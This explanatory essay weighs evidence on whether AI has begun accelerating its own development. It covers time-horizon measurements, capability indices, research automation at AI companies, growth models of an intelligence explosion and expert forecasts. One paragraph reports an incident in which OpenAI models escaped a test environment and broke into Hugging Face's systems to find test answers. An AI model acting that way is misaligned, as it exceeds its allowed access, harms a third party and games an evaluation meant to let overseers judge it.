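These remarkable results don't show that AI is speeding up its own development. If AI stopped improving tomorrow but kept producing a thousand correct proofs a week, mathematicians would fall further behind every week, so Clark's singularity would be under way without any takeoff. It is also hard to say when his definition first applied, because nobody measures how fast people understand things, and it has been a very long time since any scientist could follow all of science.

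The researchers Business Insider asked about Altman's remark mostly disagreed with him. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, said that rapid progress is not itself the singularity. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement, because current models can't keep learning from experience after training. He added that people might not notice when they cross into the singularity, just as someone falling into a black hole might not notice crossing its event horizon.

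The writer James Barrat agreed with Altman, citing an incident in July in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test answers. The incident is evidence about whether people can control AI, not about how fast AI is improving, because a badly supervised model could escape even if progress were slow.

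### What would mark the start

An intelligence explosion is a loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which then produces better AI. Gains in AI capabilities are consistent with this loop but don't prove it is happening, since developers also keep spending more on chips and staff. A rise in the share of AI research done by AI is more direct evidence, but the research might go no faster. The clearest sign would be a lasting increase in the pace of progress that money, chips and extra people can't explain.

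Takeoff could begin earlier under the AI Futures Project's definition, because fully automated coding is enough to start it, regardless of the pace of progress. Davidson's 20% threshold covers the whole economy, but most of the available measurements cover only software and AI research, so they are of little use in judging whether it has been reached.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's time horizons are the best-known measurements of AI progress. To calculate one, the group has a model attempt tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have already done against the clock, and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

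P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. At t = h the chance is exactly 50%. If β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon completes 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The 12 hours are the person's working time, and the model may need much less or much more.

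*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the series up to Claude Opus 4.6. The last row is METR's figure from May 2026.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

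In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that AI's time horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 89 days counting only from 2024. Later estimates are closer to four months. The faster doubling looks like the acceleration that a takeoff would produce. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, reports that people on social media asked whether AI was "taking off" when Mythos Preview's result came out.

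The most recent values are much less certain than they appear in the table. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. GPT-5's estimate six months earlier was three hours, so the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 implies a doubling every three months. The bottom of the interval implies a doubling every eight months, and the top implies one every six weeks. The Opus 4.6 estimate is therefore too uncertain to show whether progress slowed down after GPT-5 or became several times faster.

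METR has too few tasks that the best models fail. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. Suppose the set contained only five tasks longer than 16 hours and a model solved three. Its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so the curve could cross 50% almost anywhere. METR therefore called values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May.

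Doublings at different lengths are also hard to compare. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

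Part of the fast trend since 2024 probably comes from the easy stretch, most of which models crossed that year. Shivam gives a horizon of about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, and o1 reached 40 minutes in December. But the horizon then rose to about 12 hours in 14 months, doubling roughly every three and a half months, over a range where Fithian found that difficulty does increase steadily. The acceleration is therefore not just an artifact of the scale, though the estimate still depends on the noisy figure for Opus 4.6.

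In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to the tasks themselves. A computer can score all of them, none involves working with other agents, and few punish mistakes. METR admits these limits. Witkin also argues that the people whose completion times set the scale were a very small and unrepresentative group. If they were slow, the horizons are too long, but the trend would not necessarily change, since halving every human time would halve every horizon and leave the doubling time unchanged. Unrealistic tasks are the bigger problem, because AI might be improving much faster on work that a computer can score than on other work.

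METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. It concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

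Designing a useful test is a normal part of an AI researcher's job, so this is strong evidence that AI hasn't yet reached the level from which Bostrom measures takeoff. It is weaker evidence that AI hasn't reached the AI Futures Project's starting point, which requires only coding.

### A capability index that bent in 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, puts models that took different tests on a single scale. It gives scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023), 142.3 for o1 (December 2024), 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 167 for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, compared with about eight before. Using data up to September 2026, it later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024.

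Progress accelerated once and has been fairly steady since. The 17-point gain from GPT-5 to Astra works out to about 16 points a year, slightly above the average of 14 from o1 to Astra.

AI can't have contributed much to the acceleration of 2024. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code before February 2025. A more likely cause is reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which developers began to apply to problems with checkable answers. Since then, AI has gone from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing most of it, but the index has kept rising at roughly the same rate. If automation had doubled the pace of the whole field, the index should be rising by nearly 30 points a year.

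A steady index isn't conclusive, though, because a point near the top of the scale may represent a larger advance than a point near the bottom. The index also lags, because a model released in September depends on research done many months earlier. Much of the automation that Anthropic reports happened between February and August 2026, so if it raised the pace of progress, the effect should appear in models released in late 2026 and 2027.

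The companies are releasing models more often, but they may be releasing the same progress in smaller pieces, which is easy to mistake for such an effect. Shivam cites figures from Forbes showing that Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, while its gaps between releases in 2026 averaged about 60 days. At 15 points a year, the index would rise about 18 points in 444 days and about two and a half in 60.

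### How much of their research the companies have automated

In the same June 2026 article, by Clark and Marina Favaro, Anthropic said Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. The Insider's *Компания Anthropic, создавшая Claude, призвала притормозить развитие ИИ* reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Clark told the IMF meeting that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years.

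An AI that writes most of the code is not yet an Automated Coder, which would take over all coding work. The engineers may still decide what the code should do, break the work into parts and find out why the result fails. If the company can't do without that remaining fifth, takeoff as the AI Futures Project measures it has not begun.

Anthropic also tests how much its models can speed up a program that trains a small language model. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program 2.9 times as fast on average in May 2025, and that the average had reached 52 times by April 2026. A human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

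METR's results on a similar problem are far less impressive. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model as quickly as possible, and they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models the highly optimized program from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. The apparent gains of two older models were random noise.

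METR used these results to estimate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. On a smaller budget, the AI would achieve more. Human contributors spent about 16 hours on each 1% gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, mostly on ideas that failed. The AI models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the program, although many were not very original.

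The gap between 52 times and 1.5% is largely due to different starting points. An unoptimized program has many large and obvious savings, but few remain after experts have improved it dozens of times. Work at the frontier of AI is more like improving a program that experts have already optimized, so METR's experiment is probably the better guide to how much AI helps there. However, the experiment covered only one problem, and stronger models have come out since.

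The same caution applies to Mirendil, a start-up where a single researcher used AI tools to build a language model from scratch in three and a half months. Clark estimates that a year earlier this would have taken a team of ten or more. The saving of labor is striking, and the model does better than several leading open models, but matching what other companies have already done is easier than going beyond it.

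In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also reported on its automation overall, saying that Claude had led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude directs the work while people supervise it, a category Anthropic labels AL4. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. A model might overrate work by a similar model, but a constant bias couldn't turn a flat trend into a rise this steep. Even if the true figure for August were half as high, it would be more than ten times February's.

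OpenAI reports more limited automation. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

### Why more automation may not mean faster progress

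If Claude did 26% of Anthropic's research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real gain from that share should be somewhat smaller than 35%, since people still spend time supervising Claude-led work. By the same arithmetic, AI would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace.

The gain in research speed could also be close to zero. Suppose a team runs 74 experiments a month, then lets Claude run another 26 minor ones that nobody would have bothered with before. Claude leads 26% of the experiments, but the team's own work takes as long as it used to. Measuring the amount of code has the same weakness, because ten times as much code might include many tools that save each researcher only a few minutes.

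Even useful extra work may have to wait for chips to become available. People also have to check the results and decide what to try next, the tasks at which METR found models weakest.

AI could still be contributing to progress in a way that trends don't show. Clark notes that new ideas have become harder to find in most fields, so countries employ more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of discovery. If AI research works this way, it may already need AI's help to keep a steady pace, which would be a substantial effect but not yet a takeoff.

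Naam thinks data on how employees use AI are much less impressive than benchmark results. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His later article, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, includes figures up to October and also draws on data from Google. From June to October, the length of internal tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend predicted. He argues that benchmarks select for tidy tasks with clear answers, and that real work is messier.

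Naam's data are closer to what matters than any public test, but they cover only four months. They may also understate progress, because employees probably give an AI harder and vaguer assignments as they learn to trust it, and its success rate can then stay flat while its abilities improve. METR's tasks avoid this problem because every model attempts the same ones. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because Anthropic has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, though it reports the steepest rise in automation.

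Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. This fits the estimate that the work Claude leads speeds up progress by at most 35%. In November 2026, however, a METR study of the company suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of its progress, according to Newsroom America. The total speed-up would be about twofold if Claude also made people one and a half times as fast at the other 74% of the work.

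METR's study is the best evidence so far that takeoff may have begun, because it concerns the pace of research and comes from outside the company. But the published version is heavily redacted, so other researchers can't check how METR concluded that the pace had doubled or how long the doubling had lasted. If research stayed at twice its earlier pace, ten years of progress would take five. For the speedup to become self-reinforcing, the models this faster research produced would have to increase the pace again.

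## Whether AI that improves AI would speed up or slow down

Two opposing effects determine whether AI that improves AI would speed up or slow down. Better AI adds to the research effort, but each round of improvement also uses up some of the easier improvements. Most recent work on the intelligence explosion compares these two effects with an equation from growth economics.

### The growth equation

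The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it for AI as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, for example how efficiently developers can train a model to a given standard. E is research effort, roughly the number of researchers, and dA/dt is how fast A rises.

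The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If it is 0.5 because researchers often duplicate each other's work, doubling their number raises the pace by only 41%. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1 and research effort stays the same, the percentage growth rate of A halves every time A doubles.

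While people do the research, E can grow only as fast as companies hire. After full automation, the researchers are copies of the AI itself. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many copies, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates without any more chips or people. If λ is smaller, progress slows. If the two are equal, growth is exponential at a steady rate.

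Researchers usually express this condition through the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. When r is 1, doubling all the research done so far makes the software twice as good, which is just enough to supply the next doubling of effort. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. If r is 2, for example, the same doubling of research makes the software four times as good.

### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three fields of AI. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared its growth with estimates of how quickly each field's software had improved. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all high enough to imply acceleration.

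The ranges around those estimates are wide. The 90% interval runs from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, from 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, and from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

Counting papers also misses ideas that come from other fields. For example, the way modern language models connect their layers owes much to work in computer vision. To measure output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each field, so they had to assume software had improved at a constant pace.

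They also estimated r from OpenAI's growth since late 2022. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold. With compute weighted two-thirds and staff one-third, r is about 0.96, just below the threshold. This method ignores academic research, where staff and computing power probably grew more slowly, so the true figure may be higher. Historical data therefore leave an intelligence explosion quite possible but don't show that full automation would cause one.

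### Nine doublings

Chan and colleagues average the estimates from the three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. With these values, every doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Software improvements have recently doubled training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, the second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6.

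Nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The table compares this result with two illustrations in which the first doubling also takes 4.5 months. One uses an r of 0.727, the bottom of the interval for computer vision, and keeps β at 1.01.

| r | Length of the ninth doubling | Time for all nine | Pace afterwards |
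|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 (Chan and colleagues) | 16 days | 17 months | 11 times the original |
| 1 (illustration) | 4.5 months | 40.5 months | same as the original |
| 0.727 (illustration) | 21 months | 98 months | less than a fifth of the original |

Nine doublings make the software 512 times as good. Even with r at 0.727, they take only a little over eight years, so a slowing loop could still change AI enormously.

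The 17-month figure depends on a doubtful value of λ, 1.40. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should keep the gain below twofold. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and explain that the data can't separate λ from β very well. They hope the ratio between the two is still about right.

But how quickly progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. If both exponents were half as large, r would stay at 1.39, but progress would take about 32 months instead of 17 to become ten times as fast. Estimates of r are therefore better evidence about whether progress would accelerate than about how soon it would become extremely fast.

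The calculation also starts from today's pace, although full automation would add a huge workforce at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text, a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that many tokens equals a researcher's working day, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading companies now have thousands of people doing this work.

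With λ at 1.40, a thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress about 16,000 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill give a good reason to doubt this. Experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others, so even an infinite number of brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes. Economists tested the equation on research that grew by a few percent a year, so nobody knows how well it describes a workforce that grows a thousandfold.

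### Growth without a vertical asymptote

When each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, an infinite number of them fit into 19 months. A would grow towards infinity as that date approached, forming a vertical asymptote on a graph, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Hardly anyone expects this to happen literally, since chips and algorithms have limits.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that an asymptote is also harder to reach than the standard equation implies. The equation treats improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. But an AI has to finish and test an improvement before its successor can benefit, so progress comes in rounds, each lasting one generation time.

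Suppose that each round takes three months and squares the AI's capability, which starts at 10. Capability reaches 100 after three months, 10,000 after six, 100 million after nine and 10¹⁶ after a year. It grows faster than any exponential, and its doubling time shrinks towards zero. But capability never becomes infinite, because there are only four rounds in a year and each produces a finite gain.

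Ord proves that an asymptote requires two things:

1. The generation time must approach zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period.
2. The gains from all those rounds must add up without limit.

Rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a month, and so on, meet the first condition because they never total more than two months. Rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a month, and so on, do not, because their total length grows without limit, and larger gains cannot make up for this. But if the rounds shorten fast enough, even a constant gain from each one is sufficient.

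A continuous model can also produce growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote. Ord's example is dA/dt = A × log(A), which leads to an exponential of an exponential. This is a narrow special case among continuous equations, but if improvement comes in rounds that can't become arbitrarily short, Ord expects any faster-than-exponential growth to take this form, without an asymptote. He notes that Kurzweil also preferred this kind of growth, because it is hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

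Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. As AI takes over research, the work moves from human speed towards machine speed, so each generation of AI takes less time to develop and the growth rate rises. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth may settle into a very fast exponential, then level off as the AI approaches some limit. A rising growth rate therefore doesn't prove that growth is heading towards a vertical asymptote. A technological singularity doesn't need one, since AI that became four times as capable every three months would be 256 times as capable after a year.

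### How short could a generation become?

Training runs are probably the largest obstacle to a shorter generation time. Chan and colleagues report that a run can currently take three months or more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) argues that better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient, so AI could shorten them further.

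A company can use a gain in efficiency to shorten a training run or to train a better model, but it can't use the same part of the gain for both. If each generation made training four times as efficient, the company could halve the length of the next run and still double its effective compute. If the first run took 3 months, the next would take 1.5 and the one after that 0.75, and all the runs together would never take more than six months.

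Ord expects the time per generation to stop shrinking well before it reaches zero, because each way of improving AI takes some minimum amount of time. If that minimum were two weeks, there could still be 26 generations a year instead of four.

Companies could also rely on short additional training or better tools. But Ord doubts that better tools could achieve much if the underlying model stayed the same. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence on how much training time would limit progress.

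### Chips for experiments

A fixed supply of chips would hold back training as well as experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software. If that is right and the supply of chips stops growing, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep AI progress at its present pace.

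In a 2025 paper, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether extra research labor can make up for a shortage of chips. Ho and Whitfill explain that the answer depended on how large researchers' experiments need to be. If small experiments are enough, the data suggest that labor can replace compute. If experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, labor and compute strongly depend on each other, and a shortage of chips could stop an intelligence explosion.

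More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem in the second case. Suppose a useful experiment needs 1% of the chips used in the largest training run, and a company has enough chips for 100 such experiments a year. Better algorithms make both the experiments and the training run more productive, but the company can still run only 100 experiments a year.

Ho and Whitfill also consider a milder limit, in which compute accounts for about two-thirds of research effort. Their estimate comes mainly from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which included about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. With these weights, a company with eight times as many researchers but no more chips would only double its research effort.

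This limit cuts r to a third, lowering the central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. Only the top of the interval for language models stays above 1. The reduction is enough to reverse the conclusion, but one company's 2024 budget is weak evidence of how it would use millions of AI researchers.

The speed-up could also have a hard ceiling. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a formula from economics in which researchers and chips can replace each other only to a limited extent. One version of the formula implies that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

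A 30-fold ceiling would allow a burst of progress followed by a long slowdown. For example, if β is 1.01, as in Chan and colleagues, and the first doubling takes a thirtieth of 4.5 months, or between four and five days, each later doubling takes about twice as long as the last because research effort can't rise any further. The first five doublings would take less than five months in total, but all nine would take nearly seven years. At today's steady pace, which depends on companies adding more researchers and chips every year, all nine would take only 40.5 months.

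Nobody knows which of these limits is closest to the truth. Developers can already predict some results of large training runs from much smaller ones, and AI might get better at this. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress. This could show how much chips matter at small scales, but only a few companies could afford to repeat the study at the frontier.

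### Data and tasks that resist automation

AI companies have relied heavily on internet text, but Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that its supply will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are. Developers have partly avoided this problem in mathematics and coding by using reinforcement learning.

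AI research suits this method fairly well, because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether it got faster. In biology, it may have to wait for a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. A shortage of data might therefore limit the range of things AI becomes good at more than its ability to improve AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by separating narrow capabilities, such as improving an AI research benchmark, from the broad capabilities that matter to the economy.

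Some parts of AI research may also resist automation and hold back the rest, as in the weak-link argument. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Their model has two feedback loops. Progress in one field of research helps other fields, and a richer economy pays for more research. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and just 5% of the work automated in other sectors, growth reaches a mathematical singularity within six years.

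The simulation therefore models what happens after AI has taken over all software research, including the parts that may be hardest to automate. Davidson and colleagues show that bottlenecks elsewhere need not stop progress from speeding up, but Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

Tadepalli estimates the speed of automation from METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI takes over shorter research tasks before longer ones, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people. If people now did half the work, their share would fall to 20% after one doubling, 8% after two and 3% after three.

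This calculation's weak point is its assumption that how long a task takes an expert determines whether AI can do it. Choosing between two research directions might take an expert an hour and still be harder to automate than a week of programming. If so, automating the last few percent of tasks could take much longer than the calculation implies.

### Why more efficient AI is not always more capable AI

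The standard equation treats better software as if it supplied more researchers. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ho and Whitfill similarly argue that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve very little.

Tadepalli's model separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is how much research output a given amount of compute provides on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do.

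Suppose AI can do 60 of a laboratory's 100 equally important tasks. Halving the cost of running the AI doubles the number of AI workers on those 60 tasks but leaves the other 40 to people, who soon become the bottleneck. If the AI instead learns 20 more tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining 20, but the same chips must cover 80 tasks. An intelligence explosion needs AI to keep getting cheaper to run and to keep learning new tasks.

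Each kind has its own r, and the smaller one determines whether progress keeps accelerating. Tadepalli estimates r at 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Efficiency had the smaller r in 80% of his simulations. Under his assumptions, the cost of running enough copies of an AI is more likely to limit progress than the range of its skills.

The estimate for efficiency is very uncertain because researchers disagree about how fast it has improved. In one of Tadepalli's sources, the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell 3.2-fold a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. Another group retrained older AI designs and attributed most of the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023 to changes that help much more in larger training runs. Without those changes, efficiency rose only about 2.6-fold over the whole period,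 or roughly 9% a year.

Dividing these rates by the growth in research staff gives an r of 1.4 for the faster rate and 0.1 for the slower one. If the number of chips stopped growing, gains that depend on larger training runs would be harder to repeat, so estimates based on past data may be too high. But the slower rate may be too low, because companies already train at a scale where a new design that depends on large runs could help.

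Tadepalli combined four such estimates. None of his simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, more than knowing all his other inputs together. But his model leaves out compute for experiments, so even knowing the rate precisely would not settle whether an explosion would occur in reality.

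Ord calls an explosion in efficiency alone a "labour explosion", because it produces more AI workers but not smarter ones. He regards models of it as a lower bound, because the AI could also work on its own intelligence. But he warns that unlimited efficiency might not produce an AI that surpasses people at everything, particularly at work whose results are hard to score.

A measure of ability can even become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. METR's time horizon would be infinite for an AI that could complete tasks like those in METR's tests, at any length, with perfect reliability. That AI might still be bad at learning from experience or thinking of original ideas.

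### Is the loop self-sustaining yet?

The estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill apply when AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition that also covers research shared between people and AI. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in chips, human researchers or other outside inputs. Two of them, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, explain in a note published by METR (2026) that inconsistent definitions of "recursive self-improvement" have caused a lot of confusion.

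To apply this condition, suppose AI algorithms become 1% more efficient. This directly affects the speed of further discoveries, because existing discoveries may make new ones easier or harder to find. It also has an indirect effect, because better algorithms make AI more capable, so it does more of the research. If the two effects together make discoveries arrive more than 1% faster, the growth rate rises and the acceleration sustains itself.

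The indirect effect is the product of its steps. For example, if algorithms that are 1% more efficient make AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.8%, the loop contributes 0.4%. If any step is weak, for example because chips for experiments are scarce, the whole loop is weaker. With full automation and the standard equation, the condition becomes (1 − β) + λ > 1, which is the same as r > 1.

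Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how strong the loop is now, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each additional point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From the gains that AI engineers report, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

A gain of 9% per point, compounded over ten points, makes research about 2.4 times as productive, whereas 15% per point would make it four times as productive. AI can therefore speed up its own development a great deal without starting an explosion. Even if METR is right that AI may have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the loop could still be below the threshold.

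The 9% is a rough estimate. Engineers may overrate how much AI helps them, and faster coding may not speed up research as much. In either case, the loop would be weaker than estimated. But Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the return per point has been rising, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold.

AI companies could greatly improve the estimate by publishing how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Crossing the threshold would not guarantee a lasting explosion. One generation of models might strengthen the feedback loop enough to cross it, but a shortage of chips or data could later weaken the loop and bring it back below.

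## When forecasters expect superhuman AI

People have been predicting when superhuman AI will arrive since the 1960s. In 1965, I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The roboticist Hans Moravec first expected machines to match human intelligence by about 2010, and later moved the date to 2040. Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Good's date and Moravec's first one have passed. Vinge's period ends in a few years, and Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, is still ahead.

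Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at about ten trillion calculations a second and asked when a computer would match it. Supercomputers reached that speed well before 2010, but nobody knew what program to run on them. Forecasters today have a similar problem, because they can extend a trend in something measurable but have to guess what level of it amounts to strong AI.

### Surveys of AI researchers

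Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group, has run four surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. It asks them when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, and defines this as AI that can do every task, without help, better and more cheaply than human workers. Some participants estimate the probability for a given year, and others estimate the year for a given probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

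That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. In the newest edition it is 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published this edition in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before most of the progress in AI agents. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024.

The answers depend heavily on the wording. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. The gap is hard to explain, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. AI Impacts doesn't know the reason, but people asked about occupations may picture a particular surgeon or judge, while "every task" stays abstract.

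The headline date also depends on the method of averaging. Suppose five researchers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 at 90%, 90%, 30%, 20% and 20%. The mean is 50%, so 2047 becomes the headline date, although three of the five think it unlikely by then. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants and a headline date of 2047. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* re-analyses the same answers and arrives at 2073 by combining the two questions, fitting more flexible curves and using the median instead of the mean.

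For the newest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses. About 10% replied, and 1,580 of the replies were usable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

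Including more of them would probably bring the date forward. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff, but 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present work by then. Anthropic's staff see new models early and use them more, but people who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to take a job there.

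In a smaller, more recent poll, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The middle respondent therefore expected it between about 2029 and 2031. Yet 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough, which means many of them must expect one soon. With only 103 respondents, each of these percentages could easily be off by eight or ten points.

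### Panels and prediction platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, questions the same people every month. This can show who tends to be right, which a one-off survey can't. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute compares their answers with the public's, and also questions superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

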